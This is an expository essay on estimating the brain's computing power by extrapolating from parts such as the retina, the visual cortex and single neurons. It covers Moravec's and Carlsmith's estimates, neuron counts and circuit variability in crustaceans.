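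When the same team trained networks on noise instead of natural scenes, the networks missed some known effects, including the burst that a ganglion cell produces when a flash in a regular series fails to appear. A deep network did reproduce this burst, but researchers inferred the wrong mechanism from the network's parts. They attributed the burst to several types of bipolar cell with different timing, whereas later work, according to Virgili and Marre, traced the correct timing to an amacrine cell whose synapses weaken with use.

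### How much of the response models can predict

A neuron never responds exactly the same way twice, so no model can predict every spike. Researchers estimate how much of the variation in a cell's firing repeats when they replay the same film, and call this the explainable variance. A perfect model would capture 100% of it.

Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024), in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks*, measured this share for a standard network. They then added a layer that imitates the way photoreceptors adjust their sensitivity and speed to the light. These are the scores for the median cell:

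| Test | Standard network | With photoreceptor layer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural film, same light level as in training (primate) | 68% | 81% |
| Noise, 10 times dimmer than the dimmest training level (primate) | 24% | 54% |
| Noise, 10,000 times dimmer than in training (rat) | −52% | 54% |

A negative score means that the network did worse than always guessing the cell's average firing rate. The 54% for rats relied partly on photoreceptor settings for dim light that the researchers took from another retina recorded in dim light. On the natural film, the improved network beat the standard one with fewer adjustable numbers (about 540,000 instead of 870,000), so its advantage came from including a known piece of biology, not from size.

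Experts had given similar figures for natural scenes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), notes of an interview for Carlsmith's research, Meister put the share at something like 80%. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus, whose Stanford laboratory built the salamander network, said the correlation between model and retina is 85 to 90% as high as the correlation between the retina's own responses on different trials. Squaring those figures to convert them to shares gives 72 to 81%, so the two estimates agree.

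That leaves about a fifth of the explainable variance unexplained, which could matter. Baccus pointed out that a model could miss a tiger hiding in the bushes and lose only a tiny fraction of its score. The scores also treat each cell separately, although the brain may use patterns across many cells. E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, was more cautious than either colleague. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) describes the field as "not that close to correctly reproducing the neural code of the retina", though it adds that the goal may be in sight. One reason for his caution is that nobody can show a retina every possible picture.

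Retinas also differ between species and individuals. Chichilnisky estimated that humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell and mice perhaps 40, and retinas vary between individual monkeys too. Most of the experiments above used mice, rats, salamanders or marmosets, so applying their results to the human retina is already an extrapolation, even before extending them to the brain.

### Primary visual cortex

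The optic nerve carries signals to a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, which sends them on to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Neuroscientists have studied V1 more intensively than any other area of cortex. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Bruno Olshausen and David Field multiplied two fractions to estimate how much of V1's function they could explain. The best models accounted for about 30 to 40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes. The neurons researchers had sampled represented about 40% of the population, because electrodes tend to miss small cells and cells that rarely fire. The product is 12 to 16%, which left roughly 85% of V1's function unexplained.

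The calculation is rough. Multiplying the fractions makes a strong assumption about typicality, because it treats the cells that the electrodes missed as completely unknown. If those cells behaved just like the sampled ones, the answer would be 30 to 40%. The truth probably lies in between, but a neuron that hardly ever fires is unlikely to behave much like one that fires all the time.

Models have improved since then, but Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, still wrote that the best models predicted V1 "quite poorly" on natural stimuli. Their own networks captured about half of the explainable variance. Using that figure in the 2005 calculation, with the other fraction unchanged, raises the product only to 20%. The other fraction has probably risen too, at least in mice, where newer imaging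 methods record far more cells at once.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice watching natural films. It also predicted responses to moving dots and noise, which were not in the training films. Success on new kinds of image is stronger evidence for a model than a high score on familiar kinds, as the retina networks that failed in dim light show.

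But a good score for V1 means less than a good score for the retina. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a typical way of scoring a model of the visual cortex. A network learns from videos, and a linear regression then predicts each recorded neuron's firing rate from the network's internal values. The test covers 102 neurons in V1, 103 in the neighbouring area V2 and 211 in V4, a later stage. The score is the median neuron's correlation, which must be squared to compare it with a share of variance.

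A high score on such a test shows that the network contains the information that predicts the neuron's firing, but not which cells in the cortex supply it, because the network's units don't have to correspond to cells. A physiologist can find Meister's bipolar cells and record from them. The samples also differ in size. By 2020, Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, roughly half the number in a single human retina.

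### Easier to study, and different

Meister gives several reasons why research on the retina succeeded when research on other circuits didn't. The retina is self-contained, with clear sets of input and output cells. Researchers can remove it from the eye and keep it working in a dish. They can also control every input cell by shining patterned light on the retina, whereas someone studying the middle of the brain controls hardly any of the inputs.

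In the 2019 conversation, Meister added that the retina has a known job, which is to supply all of the brain's visual input. Researchers therefore know that they have to explain the spikes in the optic nerve. With the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, nobody can be sure which features of the spikes matter. Information in the retina also flows almost entirely in one direction, while regions elsewhere in the brain have so many connections that a signal injected into one turns up in many others.

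Scientists understand the retina because it has properties that most of the brain lacks. This selection effect makes the retina an unrepresentative sample of the brain. Fodor's perceptual modules raised the same difficulty.

Some items on Meister's list are not evidence that the retina is atypical. The retina survives in a dish and light can reach its input cells, which makes it easier to study but doesn't imply that its neurons do less work than others. The one-way flow of signals does bear on how typical the retina is, because it is a property of the circuit. Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. Feedback could make the timing of spikes matter to within a thousandth of a second, while the models of the retina average over a hundredth of a second.

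The circuits of the retina and the cortex differ in two other ways. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, far more than a retinal neuron, and the cortex probably learns more. Researchers have looked for sophisticated learning in the retina, such as the storage of images, and haven't found it. Chichilnisky expected the difference in learning to be one of degree.

All three experts nevertheless resisted the idea that the retina is a simple circuit. Meister pointed to its hundred or so cell types, its intricate wiring and its use of almost all known neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Chichilnisky saw no reason to expect some neurons to be radically simple and others radically complicated. In his view, findings about the retina tend to reappear in research on the brain 20 to 40 years later. For example, retina researchers recognised that differences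 between cell types matter well before most cortex researchers did.

Some evidence from single cells supports this. Meister said that two simple units, one for the cell body and one for its upper branches, capture a large cortical neuron fairly well, while one unit is enough in the retina. Baccus recalled an estimate of about five units per neuron. A factor of two or five is small compared with the uncertainty in most brain-wide estimates.

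But Chichilnisky admitted that a retina expert is biased towards thinking the retina valuable, and all three interviewees had built careers on it. Their best argument, that the retina has a hundred cell types and many neurotransmitters, shows that it isn't primitive, but not how much computation an average neuron does there compared with one in the cortex. When asked whether a retinal and a cortical neuron would need a similar amount of computation, Baccus said "maybe".

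### Is the cortex the same everywhere?

A patch of cortex might be a better sample than the retina. The cerebral cortex and the fibres beneath it make up about four-fifths of the brain's mass. If the cortex has the same design throughout, a thorough study of one patch would apply to most of the brain by mass.

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* (1978) that the cortex consists of repeated columns of cells that all process signals in basically the same way. On this view, the visual and auditory areas do different jobs mainly because they receive different inputs.

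In *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex* (1980), Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the neurons in a strip through the full depth of the cortex, 30 micrometres wide and 25 thick. The strip contained about 110 neurons in several areas of the brain and in five species, from mice to humans. The only exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, the area of cortex that neuroscientists know best, which had about two and a half times as many.

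Later counts disagree. In *The Basic Nonuniformity of the Cerebral Cortex* (2008), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold across ten species, nine of them primates. Carlo and Stevens recounted several areas in *Structural Uniformity of Neocortex, Revisited* (2013) and supported Rockel's team. The dispute is partly about method, because Herculano-Houzel's group dissolved whole pieces of cortex, while Carlo and Stevens counted cells under a microscope. It matters only modestly for extrapolation, because a threefold error is small compared with most of the errors in estimates of the brain's computing power.

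The best evidence on whether the columns do similar work comes from rewiring, since uniform numbers would not prove it. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. In the adult ferrets, the auditory cortex contained cells that responded to lines at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in V1 but less orderly. The animals could use this pathway to detect light, though their vision through it was less sharp than normal. The experiments show that one sensory area can take over a good part of another's work. They are much weaker evidence about areas concerned with planning or language, which nobody has rewired in this way.

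Atlases that sort cells by the genes they use suggest that areas of cortex share a common plan with local changes. In *Transcriptomic Cytoarchitecture Reveals Principles of Human Neocortex Organization* (2023), Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of human cortex and found the same 24 broad groups of cells in each. The proportions varied, and V1 again stood out, with specialised types of its own. Cell types are more varied outside the cortex. An atlas of the whole mouse brain by Yao and colleagues (2023) lists about 5,300 clusters of cells, with especially many kinds of neuron in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain.

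Extrapolating quantities from one area of cortex to another seems reasonable if the estimate allows for being a few times too high or too low and doesn't start from V1 alone. None of this evidence helps with extrapolating from the retina to the cortex, or from the cortex to the rest of the brain.

### Counting the brain's neurons

The number of neurons in the brain is a rare case where researchers can check an extrapolation against a count of the whole. *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells Make the Human Brain an Isometrically Scaled-Up Primate Brain* (Azevedo et al., 2009) reports about 86 billion neurons, somewhat fewer than the traditional round figure of 100 billion.

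The table shows the estimates of the brain's total number of neurons that someone would get by counting the neurons in only one part and scaling up by mass. The last column gives the number of other cells per neuron.

| Part | Share of brain mass | Neurons | Estimate for whole brain | Other cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 10.3% | 69 billion | 670 billion | 0.2 |
| Cerebral cortex, with the fibres beneath it | 81.8% | 16 billion | 20 billion | 3.7 |
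| Everything else | 7.8% | 0.7 billion | 9 billion | 11 |
| Whole brain | 100% | 86 billion | – | 1.0 |

An estimate of the brain's neuron count based on the cerebellum, the densely folded structure at the back of the brain, would be nearly eight times too high, because most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny, closely packed granule cells. An estimate based on the cortex would be about four times too low, even though the cortex makes up most of the brain. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30. Both start from an accurate count of the part, and the number of neurons in the whole brain is the sum of the numbers in its parts. The error comes entirely from assuming that different parts have the same number of neurons per gram.

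On a logarithmic scale, the three estimates in the table have a standard deviation of 1.0 orders of magnitude, which happens to match the illustrative figure for typicality in the earlier error calculation. Three parts are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but the illustrative figure was evidently not exaggerated.

The last column bears on the claim, wrongly repeated in textbooks for decades, that the brain contains ten glial cells for every neuron. Glial cells support and insulate neurons. The count gave about one non-neuronal cell per neuron, and some of those cells belong to blood vessels, so the ratio of glia to neurons is below one. A review of 150 years of cell counting by von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) reached the same conclusion. Ten to one is close to right for the brainstem and the other small parts in the third row, but about fifty times too high for the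 cerebellum.

Azevedo's team also extrapolated, since nobody can count 86 billion cells one at a time. They dissolved the tissue of four men's brains to free the cell nuclei, stirred the liquid so that each drop was typical of the rest, and counted the nuclei in small samples, using a stain that marks neurons. This was possible only because the number of neurons, unlike what they compute, doesn't depend on how they are arranged.

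## From retina to brain and the choice of scaling factor

Azevedo's team could count the brain's neurons from a few well-mixed samples. Estimating how much computation those neurons do is harder, and the best-known attempt starts from the retina. Hans Moravec spent decades writing vision programs for robots, so he knew how many computer instructions it took to find an edge in a picture, a task the retina also performs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used that instruction count to estimate the computing power of the retina and then of the whole brain.

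### Moravec's calculation

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, one from each ganglion cell. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting one detection, of an edge or of movement, in its own patch of the image.
2. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second.
4. So matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions a second.
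5. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100,000 billion, or 10<sup>14</sup>, instructions a second.

Moravec's answer is in instructions rather than FLOP. Grace (2015) converts it to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, a difference too small to matter here. Some of the inputs are debatable. For example, Moravec chose ten images a second because people can't tell separate frames apart above that rate, but they notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would multiply the answer by five.

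Scaling from the retina to the brain by volume implicitly assumes that an average neuron in the brain does a hundred times as much computing as one in the retina. The brain's estimated 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, divided among 100 billion neurons, come to 1,000 per neuron. The retina's billion instructions a second, divided among about 100 million neurons, come to ten per neuron.

Moravec thought 1,000 instructions a second was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

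In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that for his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up by number of neurons and reached 10 trillion operations a second. For the 1998 book *Robot*, he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised his answer tenfold to 100 trillion, though his figure for the retina stayed at a billion.

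This account doesn't quite fit the numbers, because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 1 trillion rather than 10 trillion. Moravec may have left out the photoreceptors, which make up most of the retina's neurons, or already partly allowed for the size of the cells. Carlsmith attributes the figure of 100 trillion to the 1988 book, so it isn't certain when Moravec gave each figure.

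A more serious problem with the volume factor is the retinal size it assumes. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but anatomists usually put its area at about 11 square centimetres. With a retina of that size, the factor drops from 100,000 to a few thousand, which more than cancels the increase from switching to volume.

### Five ways to scale up

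Carlsmith compared the brain with the retina on five measures. Each gives a scaling factor, and multiplying it by Moravec's billion gives an estimate for the brain:

| Measure | Brain divided by retina | Estimate for the brain (calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
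| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |

The ranges for mass and volume are wide because of disagreement about the retina, not the brain. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, while the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. Carlsmith gives a single figure for energy use only because he relied on one calculation, which starts from Sarpeshkar's estimate of the retina's weight. The synapse factor is based on an assumed one billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith could not trace the source of that number.

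The right scaling factor is a measure that rises in proportion to computation, but nobody knows which measure does. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg debated this with Moravec in print in 1998. Sandberg rejected volume because of differences in "tissue structure and constraints" and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that neuron count is a poor measure because evolution can replace one large neuron with two small ones that together use the same energy and materials.

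Sandberg also called the retina "a highly optimized and fairly stereotypal neural structure" that could bias the result. Moravec also considered it unusual, and thought that evolution had perfected it and packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. If so, scaling by volume gives too high an answer, and 10<sup>14</sup> is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. Others suspect the answer is too low, because the retina learns less and has fewer connections per neuron than the cortex.

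The cerebellum offers a partial test of whether to scale by neuron count or by mass. It holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its mass, so scaling by neuron count attributes most of the brain's computing to it, while scaling by mass attributes only a tenth. Carlsmith cites reports that some of the very few people without a cerebellum have only mildly affected intelligence, though others have severe impairments and movement often suffers. This would be surprising if the cerebellum did 80% of the brain's computing, so it counts against treating all neurons as equal.

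Energy use is probably the best of the five scaling factors. Signalling uses energy, and evolution is unlikely to have preserved tissue that used energy while doing little. But between a quarter and two-fifths of the energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling, and that share may differ between the retina and the brain.

### More expensive retinas

Moravec counted only the detection of edges and movement. The retina also adjusts to changing light, anticipates where a moving object will be, and suppresses its signals while the eye jumps between points. To cover more of these functions, Carlsmith used artificial networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells.

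One was an early version of the salamander network from Baccus's laboratory. It needs about 20 billion FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity. Nearly all of that goes into the first layer, which processes the image, and many cells can share it. The cost for a retina of a million ganglion cells depends heavily on how many do:

| Cells sharing the first layer | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for the retina |
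|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| About 10, as in a typical experiment | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 676 | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 2,500 | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |

Carlsmith used the last row but admitted he had no clear way to pick the number of cells. The other network, which Batty and colleagues built in 2017 for primate cells, performs about 100,000 FLOP for each 0.83 milliseconds of activity. If every ganglion cell needs its own copy, the retina requires 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

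These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Scaling them up by the same factors of 1,000 to 1,000,000 gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. With Moravec's figure included, the estimates based on the retina range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

Five of those eight orders of magnitude come from the retina and three from the scaling factor. Knowing what a circuit does isn't enough to estimate accurately how much computation it takes to do it. The range would be even wider if it accounted for the possibility that the retina is atypical.

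The high figures are probably overestimates. An image classifier that takes in larger, full-colour pictures runs at about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses on a black-and-white image 50 pixels wide, even though the classifier has to recognise objects as well as detect edges. The researchers who built the retina networks wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to minimise compute. The network with a photoreceptor layer beat a larger standard network, which shows that compute can be reduced.

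But reproducing every spike is also a stricter requirement than detecting edges, so some of the gap may be real. Carlsmith treats the results as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

### Starting from the visual cortex

The visual cortex is another possible starting point. Networks trained to label photographs develop units that respond to edges and curves, as many cells in the visual cortex do. Carlsmith therefore asked what follows if an image classifier performs some of the visual cortex's functions.

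The classifier was EfficientNet-B2. Given five guesses, it finds the right label out of 1,000 for about 95% of photographs, roughly as often as a person does. It uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

To scale this up, Carlsmith needed two more numbers. The first was the share of the brain's capacity used to recognise objects. The second was how much more computation a classifier would need to match a person in all conditions, since existing classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of photograph.

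| Estimate | Share of the brain's capacity | Extra computation | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Middle | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> |
| High | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

In the middle row, for example, 100 times 10<sup>10</sup> is 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. If that is 0.1% of what the brain does, the whole brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

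Both numbers are guesses, and Carlsmith says the factor of 1,000 came "out of thin air". The share of the brain may not have a true value. In mice, the neurons in V1 that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, so no patch of tissue is devoted to recognising objects. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the same kind of estimate from speech recognition and machine translation, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made one from the ability to locate sounds. They assumed that each ability uses between 0.1% and 1% of the brain, and their estimates range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>.

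### Synapses, spikes and a single neuron

Carlsmith's preferred range, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, is based on how often spikes arrive at synapses. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals a second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per arrival, to cover learning and the way a spike's effect builds and fades, raises the top of the range to 10<sup>17</sup>. Computing when each neuron fires adds a similar amount.

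Most of this apparent measurement of the whole brain is also extrapolated from parts. Anatomists count synapses in small pieces of tissue. Physiologists record firing rates from a limited number of mostly active cells, though by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's V1 hardly fire.

The firing rate, at least, can be checked against the whole brain's energy use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that if neurons in the human cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes. That rules out the 100 spikes a second that several older estimates assumed.

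The number of FLOP per arrival has no such check. The calculation also counts no FLOP for a synapse while no spike is arriving. If a computer had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, it would need at least 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

The most extreme extrapolation starts from a single cell. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues took a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from the cortex and trained an artificial network to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network of seven layers to do it well. Carlsmith worked out the cost for each millisecond:

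- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 units ≈ 5.7 million multiplications
- Other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million multiplications

This comes to roughly 10 million a millisecond, or 10<sup>10</sup> a second. Multiplied by 100 billion neurons, it gives 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

Most neurons are very different from this one, especially the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum, which have few synapses. Applying the figure only to the cortex's 16 billion neurons lowers the total to about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. More importantly, a useful model may not have to reproduce the voltage so exactly. For the same 100 billion neurons, the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich's simple spiking model needs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a millionth of the original total. Izhikevich argues that it behaves much like far more detailed models.

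### How independent the estimates are

Several of these estimates fall between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because many of them share inputs. Published estimates based on synapses and spikes range from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and almost all multiply the same few quantities, so a flaw in that approach would make all of those wrong. The visual cortex estimates add little support, because someone who already expected 10<sup>15</sup> could easily have chosen guesses that produced it.

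The best case of independent agreement is between Moravec's estimate and the synapse count. Moravec's billion calculations per second for the retina, divided by its billion or so synapses, give about one calculation per synapse per second. The simplest synapse count gives between 0.1 and 1. One figure comes from robot vision and the other from recordings of neurons, so their agreement is some evidence for the rate. But both figures are rates per synapse, and multiplying them by the number of synapses in the brain gives similar totals without adding evidence that the brain's synapses work like the retina's.

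The high estimates may share a flaw too. The retina networks and the single-neuron network are all deep networks that researchers made large enough to fit the data, without showing that anything smaller would fail. The estimates of how much computation it takes to model a neuron could all be high because of this method as much as because of the neurons themselves.

The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit that doesn't depend on finding a typical part. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit at body temperature, and 20 watts is enough to erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. An ordinary computer operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer with the brain's energy supply could perform at most about 10<sup>21</sup> of them a second. The limit isn't strict, because the brain need not work through ordinary computer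 operations, but many of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought the true requirement was well below it. The limit is too high to help anyone choose between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>.

### The chess check

Moravec did try to check his figure for the whole brain. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, about 1/30 of that figure. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported the retina calculation.

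The 1/30 is Deep Blue's speed divided by Moravec's estimate, not a measurement, so a different estimate would have given a different fraction. If the brain performed 10<sup>17</sup> instructions a second, Kasparov's efficiency would be about 1/30,000, which is no less plausible for an organ that didn't evolve to play chess. Moravec himself estimated that people do general calculation at less than one instruction a second, an efficiency below 1 in 10<sup>14</sup>. Because the efficiency could vary so widely, almost no result could have counted against his estimate of the brain's speed.

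The speed a computer needs to play chess at a given level also depends on its software. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Phones of that time ran at most about a billion instructions a second. Because the software had improved, repeating Moravec's check with Pocket Fritz would give an efficiency of 1/100,000, even though human brains had not changed.

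Moravec's second check was based on memory capacity. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. Computers have tended to have about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so this also suggests 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. But that ratio reflects what customers find convenient, and the single byte per synapse was a guess. To be convincing, a check would have to use numbers chosen before anyone saw the answer.

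### Enough, necessary and equivalent

People who quote these estimates often don't say whether they mean an amount that is enough, the minimum necessary, or an equivalent amount. Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose a town has a brick bridge and wants another across the same river. If the first contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for the second. The count doesn't show how many are necessary, because a cleverer design might need far fewer. And if the first bridge is made of steel, there is no definite number of bricks it is equivalent to.

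Carlsmith estimates how much computation is enough to match the brain, which can be far more than is necessary. A person multiplying two long numbers mentally uses a huge number of spikes to do what a computer does in one operation. Similarly, counting transistor activity in a computer chip greatly overstates the calculations the chip performs. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, but doesn't try to estimate the minimum.

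Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed yet another question, how much computing power brain emulation would need. Emulation means copying the brain's workings in software. Their estimates ranged from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for the levels of detail that participants in a 2007 workshop thought most plausible. Grace compares these estimates with Moravec's. At 2015 prices, renting enough computing power would have cost $3 an hour by Moravec's estimate and $1 trillion an hour by the highest of theirs. Both could be right, because a program can do a brain's work without copying its cells.

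### What recent AI adds

As of 2026, AI systems write complex software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. When a system does such a task, the computing power it used was enough for that task. Developers of the leading models rarely publish how much computing power their models use, but we can estimate it roughly, because a transformer performs about two FLOP per active weight for each token. A model with 100 billion active weights that writes 100 tokens a second would run at 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. A team of a thousand copies would use 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

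If those assumptions are roughly right, recent AI is good evidence that a lot of skilled intellectual work doesn't need 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. It is much weaker evidence about everything a brain can do, since success at mathematics doesn't show how much computation it would take to look after a toddler. The comparison also leaves out the computation used in training, whereas a brain learns and acts on the same 20 watts. Moravec expected training to need more powerful machines. In 1998 he suggested that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots.

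The arrival of powerful hardware also can't show whether Moravec's estimate for the brain was right. He predicted that computers suitable for humanlike robots would be cheap in the 2020s, and graphics cards costing about $1,000 did reach 10<sup>14</sup> low-precision operations a second early in the decade, but humanlike robots didn't appear with them. The estimate may have been too low, or it may have been right and the software was missing.

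Some researchers now use the estimates as a unit of measurement. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates how much computing a civilisation's energy supply could support and expresses the results in human brains, at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s each (range 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>). Sharma calls the unit a yardstick, "not a literal claim" about reproducing a mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that counting operations avoids having to decide what counts as one AI individual, but that the totals are hard to interpret without some idea of what a given number of operations amounts to.

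Using 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s as a unit causes few problems, because a reader who prefers 10<sup>15</sup> can multiply the number of brains by ten. But Sharma also concludes that the brain gets between about 30 and 3,000 times as much computation from a joule of energy as current AI hardware does, and this conclusion depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is used. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and 20 watts, a brain performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule, compared with the 10<sup>12</sup> that Sharma assumes for AI chips in practice. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, it performs 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, and the chips are twice as efficient as the brain.

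## Complete wiring diagrams and what they predict

We could know the brain's computing power and still not know what the brain does with it. To find that out, many neuroscientists want a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist for a worm and a fruit fly. Because these maps include every neuron, researchers do not have to assume that unmapped neurons are typical. The remaining doubt is whether known neurons and connections are enough to predict known behaviour, which is a question about the composition rule.

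### One rhythm, many circuits

Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the muscles of the stomach. One circuit in it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, about once every second and a half. Physiologists worked out the circuit's wiring decades ago.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They had five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, and simulated every combination:

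(5 × 5 × 6) sets of neurons × (5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup>) sets of synapse strengths = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. About 20% of the model circuits fired their bursts in the right order. A stricter test used 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the lobsters' range on all 15.

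Those 452,516 circuits had little else in common. All 150 sets of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every value from absent to the strongest setting. The seventh, from the second group of neurons to the third, was almost always weak. It is also weak in the living animal, so the search correctly predicted one part from the behaviour of the whole.

Someone who recorded the rhythm alone could not work out the synapse strengths from it, nor could someone predict the rhythm from only the wiring diagram, since four-fifths of the circuits with that wiring failed to produce bursts in the right order. Some of these circuits had a synapse set to zero, which strictly speaking changes the diagram. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses and different neurons. One produces a normal rhythm, while in another a single neuron fires without pause and the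 other two are silent.

A later modelling study of the same circuit has its conclusion in its title, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a connectome, which records the synapses but leaves out most of the neurons' own electrical properties.

All of these circuits were simulations, but real ones vary too. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the circuit's important properties. The rhythm in crabs continues through large changes in temperature and acidity. It breaks down under extreme changes, revealing hidden differences between the animals.

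### Why the average neuron can mislead

Neuroscientists often deal with such variation by measuring a property in many animals and building a model from the averages. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) tested this method on simulated neurons, where they could check the result. They made 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, each of which measures how readily the membrane can let a certain kind of ion through. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike per burst, but a model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three.

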